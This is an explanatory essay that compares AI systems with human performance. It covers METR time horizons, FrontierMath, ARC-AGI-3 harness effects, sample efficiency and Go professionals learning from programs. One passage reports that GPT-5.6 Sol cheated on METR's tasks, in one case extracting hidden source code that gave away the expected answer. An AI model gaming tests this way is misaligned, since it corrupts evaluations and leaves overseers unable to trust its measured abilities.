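Machines have passed people at Go, and KataGo still beats everyone who plays normally. But ratings and crossing times describe average performance, and a system far above the human range on average can make mistakes that no good human player would make. These mistakes matter most when someone can gain from them, as in fraud detection. Go should be an easy game to defend because its rules never change and a program can practise against unlimited opponents.

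### The length of task that a model can complete

General models perform thousands of different tasks, some well and some badly, so it is harder to place them in the human range. METR proposed a common scale, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

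METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

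*P* is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, summarises the early results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 about 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes more recent values from METR's data file:

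| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
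| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019. Metavert reports METR's corrected doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days.

The value for Mythos Preview is uncertain because METR had too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It reported Mythos Preview's value as at least 16 hours.

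In June, cheating made it hard to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as a sound measurement.

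*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from an enlarged set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because it would be very expensive to have experts spend weeks on each task. Any error in those estimates would directly cause an error in the horizon.

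A model with a one-week horizon is not necessarily better than the best programmers. The people METR timed were new to each task, and an employee who knows the project may be much quicker. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work.

### FrontierMath

Progress in mathematics was even faster. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent between January and October 2025. That spring, Epoch AI had invited about forty mathematicians and students to work in teams on a selection of the problems for a few hours. The average team solved about 19 percent, and 35 percent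 of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22 percent, slightly more than the average team.

When Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

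The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model cannot get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise, since the earlier models failed on nearly every problem.

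Nobody has measured how people do on Tier 4 as a whole. A specialist given weeks might solve the problems in her own field but make no progress on the others. A model that solves all 43 therefore has greater breadth than any one person. But solving set problems, like proving theorems, is only part of a mathematician's work.

### Success half the time and success most of the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar for METR's horizon. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed far more often. The 80 percent horizons in the table are a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50 percent ones, and they rank the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a longer 80 percent horizon than Claude Opus 4.6, though its 50 percent horizon is only about half as long.

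Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much further. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons in the table imply that *β* is about 0.8. If the same curve held up to 99 percent, the model's horizon at that level would be only about three and a half minutes of human work. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result. The comparison with humans also needs care, because METR's human times come only from successful attempts, and professionals do not finish every 17-hour task either.

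Failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it fully for those.

Companies' records of their own work show shorter horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's type of curve to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

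| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially at 80 percent, where the curve extends far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. But they suggest why observers disagree about the speed of progress. In seven months the 50 percent horizon grew about 2.6-fold, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed.

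In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on 80 percent success and concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Faisal reports Naam's figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam is right that a score on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over. His evidence does less to weaken the claim that models are improving fast, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled at both task lengths.

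### Uneven ability

The same agents can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another. At OpenAI they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that over thirty months AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems but remained quite bad at long pieces of writing.

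Until recently, AI models were poor at using a computer the way an office worker does. OSWorld, a test from 2024, consists of 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as editing a spreadsheet. Computer science students completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model at the time about 12 percent. By early 2026, about two years later, the best models scored slightly higher than the students. But the tasks are short, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that agents could do many of them with typed commands, hardly using the screen, and that about a tenth of the tasks contained serious errors. Outscoring the students is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do a full day of a clerk's work.

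Research contains both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A test of engineering would have missed this failure. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended in much the same way. Two cases are very few, though, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may judge another answer harshly.

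METR's November update also included tasks of this sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers score the tests. The researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR placed every model from a year earlier clearly below its standard for designing tests and Claude Opus 5.5 on the borderline, just above it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it cannot yet say how long models will take to get from there to the level of a good researcher.

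### Do machines pause at human level?

Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI will soon level off near human intelligence. AI did not level off near human performance in chess, Go or ImageNet, and it has shown no sign of doing so in mathematics so far. One would expect this if progress comes from more computation and better algorithms, because neither depends on the level of human skill. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the two together increase the effective computation available for AI about tenfold each year.

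A system that learns by copying people can be expected to pause near the best human level, because its examples contain few performances above it. DeepMind tested this with Go. It trained one network to predict the moves in professionals' games and had another learn by playing against itself. The copying network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was the stronger player within a day. Human examples didn't limit the self-taught network, because the rules of Go determined which side had won each game.

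Language models begin by copying human text, so they face the same limit. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that the resulting gains came largely without bigger training runs and were greatest where answers are easy to verify. A computer can check a program or a mathematical answer in seconds at almost no cost, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is worthwhile.

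Progress on checkable tasks may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, which found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

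Machines seem able to surpass people even at skills that are not easy to score. AI systems have recently out-persuaded expert humans, for example, though persuasion can only be scored by seeing whether people change their minds or behaviour. Easy scoring also doesn't guarantee that machines will pass through the human range quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and anyone with the hardware can score an attempt by running it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further percent.

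METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record, starting from a program that people had already made 33 times as fast, which left only the hardest improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimated that some models were not better value than people on any budget, and that the others were better value only on budgets of up to $3,300 at most. The project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable, though many were not very original.

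## Do machines learn as efficiently as people?

Machines that have passed people at a task have usually had far more practice. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played many professional lifetimes' worth of Go in three days. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and it matters most in work with few examples to learn from.

### Words heard and words read

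In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues analysed day-long recordings of American children under four and found that the children heard an average of about 12,300 adult words a day. At that rate, a child hears about 58 million words by age thirteen. Researchers often use a round figure of 100 million, which allows for talkative families and some reading.

The leading AI companies no longer disclose how much text they train on, but some developers of open models do. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens:

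36 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 27 trillion words  
27 trillion ÷ 100 million = 270,000

The model therefore had about 270,000 times as many words as the child. Someone who heard 12,300 words a day would need about six million years to hear them all.

Breadth explains part of this gap. Qwen3 learned 119 languages and dialects, along with much law, medicine and programming that no thirteen-year-old knows. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues found that models learn most features of English grammar from 10 to 100 million words, but need billions of words to learn common-sense knowledge.

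Children also learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train Qwen3. But most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to talk with only modest delays. Sight probably explains little of the gap in language, though it may explain more of the gap in common sense.

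### Models with a child's ration of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Its two main tracks limit entrants to 100 million and 10 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 percent of the first round's words came from sources that resemble what children hear, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Many of the tests concern grammar, for example whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps".

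In the first round, the winning entry did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants gave their models easy text before hard text, as parents do, but this seldom helped. In the second round, the entries that used more computation tended to score higher. One way to use more computation is to train on the same text many times. A child hears most sentences only once, so the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text in 2025. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two word limits for the latest round and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

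BabyLM has shown that a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, given plenty of computation. It has not produced a model that can converse like a thirteen-year-old. The trillions of words used to train commercial models seem to contribute mostly to knowledge and reasoning, and nobody has shown how to get those from as little text as a child needs.

Machines have closed a similar gap in video games. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games from about 38 days of play per game. In 2021 EfficientZero did about as well on a set of 26 games with two hours of play on each, the same practice time that DeepMind had given its human tester. EfficientZero learned to predict what would happen next in each game and planned its moves by simulating them. It used a lot of computation to make up for having little experience.

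### Did evolution do part of the training?

One reply is that these comparisons leave out evolution, which shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before the child heard a word. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so animals can inherit some skills almost complete.

The size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit this way. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A model with 100 billion numbers at one byte each is about 130 times as large. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so even if the whole genome described nothing else, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes can specify kinds of neuron, rough wiring and rules for learning, but they cannot contain nearly as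 much detailed knowledge as a trained model.

A short set of rules may still have taken a very long search to find. Evolution could have tested billions of brains to find a few good ways of learning. On this view, it gave people a better learning method rather than stored knowledge. The nearest equivalent in AI is the decades researchers have spent on network designs and training methods, which the token count also leaves out.

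Recent skills are a useful test because evolution cannot have prepared people for them. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. Programming is less than a century old. A student who read about programming at 240 words a minute, eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would get through about 140 million words in four years. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model for programming, on 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly 30,000 times as much. The student draws on inherited abilities, since reading uses parts of the brain that evolved for recognising objects and understanding speech. But students are not born knowing what a loop is, and they still learn it from a few examples.

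### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built a test of how efficiently people and machines learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of 135 small video games that the foundation designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

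The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They require only an understanding of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. Infants seem to grasp much of this very early, so evolution may still give people a head start.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *a* is the number of actions the machine took and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level on their first try. A machine that takes twice the human median scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times the median scores 1 percent. The score for a level can slightly exceed 100 percent, but the score for a game cannot. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so the time a machine spends computing between moves does not affect its score.

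Humans can solve every game, but not everyone can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about ten members of the public tried each game and at least two had to finish it. Among the 25 public games, all ten people who tried the easiest one finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. The published results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on these games.

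The next table shows AI models' progress on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden and which are harder than the public ones. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
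| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent took about six months. The average tester scored an estimated 48 percent on the easier public games, so Astra is probably better at these games than a typical person, even on the standard harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted the foundation's expectation that machines would need much more exploration than people even when they could solve a game. Astra worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own.

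Training on similar games could explain some of the improvement. The foundation warns that developers can generate thousands of such games and train on them, which would raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. It suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their numbering of colours without being given it. *Schema* (2026) notes that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3's public release score at most 30 percent on the basic harness. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to tell whether similar games contributed.

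### Why 99.9 percent is a different measurement

The two September scores differ because the harnesses let Astra remember different things. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI found in July that this harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long, so the model had to work out much of the game again on each turn. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses a long record instead of dropping the oldest moves.

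These two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

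The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because all of them run under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, since a person remembers at the tenth move what she was planning at the ninth. Neither score accounts for the trillions of words a model was trained on or the cost of running it. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

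Other harnesses have produced high scores with older models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game and use it to plan. They reported 99 percent on the public games with two Claude models, but the foundation had not verified the scores. A harness that suits known games can fail on others. In the foundation's own trials, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another.

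ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra, a 2026 model, can learn the world of a small, unfamiliar game from about as much experience as a person needs. The ARC Prize Foundation does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones. An employee who solves a problem on Monday, for example, usually remembers the solution on Friday. Language models are poor at continual learning because companies normally freeze a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, before releasing it.

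Updating those numbers can erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model has two numbers, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and calculates *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. With both set to 1, it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Training on the new example alone raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 3 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> unchanged, because *w*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on that answer. The model then answers 4 instead of 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Setting the numbers to 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training will not reach that solution unless it includes the old example.

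A large model uses the same numbers for many skills, so it has the same problem on a much bigger scale. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, or limit changes to the numbers that matter most for earlier skills, as James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017. Both methods reduce forgetting, but neither guarantees that the model will keep every old skill. A company would also have to retest the model after each update, because one bad lesson could affect every customer.

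Language models mostly rely on in-context learning instead. The user puts instructions, examples or records in the model's input, and the model uses them without changing its weights. If someone explains an invented card game, a good model can play it immediately, but once the conversation ends, the next instance has no information about the game. Astra's weights were identical in both September tests, so the harness results show how much depends on what stays in the input.

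Agents can get around this by keeping notes. Agno, which sells software for building agents, had the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with notes based on what GPT-5.6 had learned. If those notes described the same games, using them is more like following a walkthrough than acquiring a general skill. Such notes would still be useful in a company, where many agents face the same problems.

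A robot test from November 2026 is more demanding because the situation changes after practice. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that Artificial Analysis gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. All nine models moved around a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Written instructions may be a poor way to learn to grasp things, and the robot's controls may also have contributed to the failure. Without scores from before the practice, it is hard to tell how much the models learned from it.

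### The chief executive

Ngo's example of the chief executive is a hard test of sample efficiency. A large company makes only a few decisions a year that determine its future, and their results may take a decade to appear, so a machine would have to rely on skills it had learned elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that models can carry skills over in this way. The models that play ARC-AGI-3 learned mostly from text and from tasks such as programming, yet they can work out unfamiliar rules within a few dozen moves. A chief executive also has to discover how a new situation works, but she rarely gets a clear signal that she has succeeded. The foundation argued in the spring that models can automate work only where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Astra's later results weaken the claim about knowledge, since the games are new to it. They provide much less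 evidence about work that nobody can check.

Some closer evidence comes from a shop that Anthropic let Claude run in its office in 2025, with suppliers and real customers. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold some goods below cost and lost money. Newer models made the shop profitable in most weeks, although Anthropic had not trained them to run shops. An agent that Anthropic added as the shop's chief executive was less successful, and approved far more requests for leniency than it refused.

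This improvement suggests that general progress carries over to management. But a shop makes many small sales, and the owner finds out quickly when a price is too low. A chief executive who buys a rival company may never know whether another choice would have been better. The research results that experts rejected in July also required judgement without a quick test, which is a further reason for caution.

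People also generalise imperfectly, since practice at one skill helps little with unrelated ones. A board hiring a chief executive usually looks for someone with decades in business. A model has been trained on far more text about business than any candidate has read, but it has much less experience of being responsible for business outcomes.

### Learning a skill once

Poor sample efficiency matters less if many copies can use the skill learned in one training run. If a machine needs *r* times as much practice as a person, and *n* copies then use the skill, the practice per copy is *r* / *n* times a person's. This is less than a person needs whenever *n* is larger than *r*. If *r* is 270,000, the 290,000 instances in the earlier example would be just enough. This benefits a company that sells the same model to every hospital, but not a hospital with only one X-ray to read.

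The calculation assumes that developers can supply enough practice. For games and programming, a computer can generate as much as anyone will pay for, but human text is more limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text, which is only about eight times what Qwen3 was trained on. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. That should work best where simulations are accurate and experience is easy to gather, unlike in drug development, where a trial takes years no matter how many copies of a model are running.

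Copying also helps less with knowledge that is local or soon out of date. An agent in an accounts department has to learn which suppliers send late invoices and which manager wants to approve them. It can pass its notes to other agents in the same department, but the notes are useless to another firm and need correcting whenever a supplier or manager changes. In such jobs, a machine that needs many examples to learn would make costly mistakes at every new employer, even if its general training had been cheap.

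## Can people keep pace by learning from machines and using them?

The staff of an accounts department know things that a newly installed agent does not, and they can use the agent in their work. Together they may do better than either would alone. People can also study how a machine does a task and then do it better themselves. If both methods work well enough, better machines will raise human performance too.

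### AI as one more tool

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that biology does not limit human ability. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They regard AI as another technology that gives people power. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

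They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed. Someone playing chess with a program's help can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. But they think few real-world tasks require long, rapid calculations. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system. On other tasks, such as forecasting elections, they expect trained people with simple tools to keep performing about as well as AI.

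François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, made the related claim in 2017 that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that each brain is one module in a much larger system, which has long been improving itself. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of this claim in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet also thinks that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, now limit what they can do, so a better brain would achieve little by itself.

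The history of arithmetic partly supports the idea that people can keep pace, since children now easily learn what Samuel Pepys had to hire a tutor for. But machines can also draw on civilisation's knowledge and tools. A language model has read far more of the written record than any person could, and an agent can run programs, search databases and order equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge within organisations is never written down, which still gives their staff an advantage.

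How much anyone gets out of a civilisation also depends on their brain. In the twentieth century several researchers raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the animals learned to read. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) objects to Chollet's emphasis on individual minds, on the grounds that it doesn't matter whether the intelligence belongs to one agent or to many. A million AI instances that share their notes would have something like a civilisation of their own.

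Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, objects that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains are as good at it as anything could be. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never made this claim about unaided brains. Better data, training and AI can all improve human forecasts, so progress in AI can improve both human and machine forecasting.

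That is a fair reply, but it makes their position very hard to refute. People who can hand in an AI's answer never fall behind it in principle, even if they contribute nothing, and the same is true of mathematicians who are allowed to use the model. Whether they keep pace in a more interesting sense depends on what they add. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this problem, writing that a person who has to approve everything an AI does usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a competitor that skips the check. They expect people to spend more of their time specifying tasks and monitoring systems. That work may be necessary to keep control of AI, but it does not show that people improve the AI's answers.

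### Professional Go since 1950

Go is a good test of how much experts can learn from a machine. Records of professional games list every move, and players may not consult a program during a match, so any improvement in their moves must come from what they learned beforehand.

In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position they had KataGo choose a move, and then used it to estimate the chance of winning after its own move, *w*<sub>AI</sub>, and after the human's, *w*<sub>human</sub>. The decision quality index, in percentage points, is

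DQI = 100 − (*w*<sub>AI</sub> − *w*<sub>human</sub>)

For example, if KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 49 percent, the professional's move scores 97.

The index was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement in the earlier period. Their estimates control for who was playing, so they may miss progress from each new generation starting at a higher level. The same control makes the later rise more convincing, because it means people who were already professionals got better.

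Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. This move should come later as the records grow, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. New moves also got better. They scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before 2016 and only about 0.09 points lower afterwards, even though other moves improved by about 0.60 points.

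Players might simply have memorised what the programs did. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this explanation, three on the quality of moves and two on their novelty:

1. They removed the 40 percent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
2. They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that is new to the records, so players can hardly have memorised the best reply. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
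3. They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, which should take a player out of any memorised sequence. These replies improved as well.
4. They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also began to come earlier in the game.
5. They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, dated just before the programs appeared. If people had been copying such games, many of their "new" moves would no longer have counted as new. The trend hardly changed.

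As Shin and colleagues conclude, these tests together make it unlikely that memory explains the whole improvement, but it could still explain a large part. For example, KataGo's second choice may be another program's first, so players could have memorized some of the moves that passed the first test. They may also remember general shapes that are useful in many positions.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) finds that seeing an AI's moves may not improve Go players much, but seeing its reasoning seems to help. Professionals could study AlphaGo's match games in 2016, but they could not analyse positions with a program of that strength until 2017. From then on, they could try any move, see how it changed the chance of winning and follow the likely replies.

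### The remaining gap in Go

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used the Go program Leela Zero to judge 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019. Before strong programs became available, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. The largest reduction they report is 48 percent.

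On average, about 70 percent of the gap remained. A professional who loses 1.71 percentage points of win probability on each of her first fifteen moves, against a program that loses none, falls from an even chance of winning to roughly 24 percent, with most of the game still to play. At the old rate of loss, she would have fallen to 13 percent. Choi and colleagues put the best human players at an Elo rating of about 3,800 and recent programs far above 4,000, and they think even top professionals have no chance of beating these programs.

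Younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. They were probably more willing to use the programs, but Choi and colleagues had no records of who did, so they used age as a proxy. The study therefore has no group of professionals known to have gone without AI. The timing is still strong evidence, because the yearly improvement had been tiny and became about seventeen times as fast after the first of these programs came out in February 2017.

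What players learned also made their play more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight moves in one corner of the board. The combined share of the four most popular patterns stayed between 8 and 13 percent of play for fifteen years, then rose to as much as 37 percent. One pattern that almost nobody had used reached 18.7 percent alone. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

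The strongest tenth of players concentrated on the new patterns more than the weakest tenth did. Choi and colleagues suggest that using a program's advice takes considerable skill, because the advice comes without an explanation of why one pattern is better than another. Converging on the new patterns is reasonable if they are better. But players who learn from similar programs may also share those programs' mistakes, just as copies of one model make the same mistakes.

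Professional Go players' whole style of play has moved closer to that of Go programs. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They add stones at random and record which groups and areas become safer or weaker together. They call the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links "strategic tension". It is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

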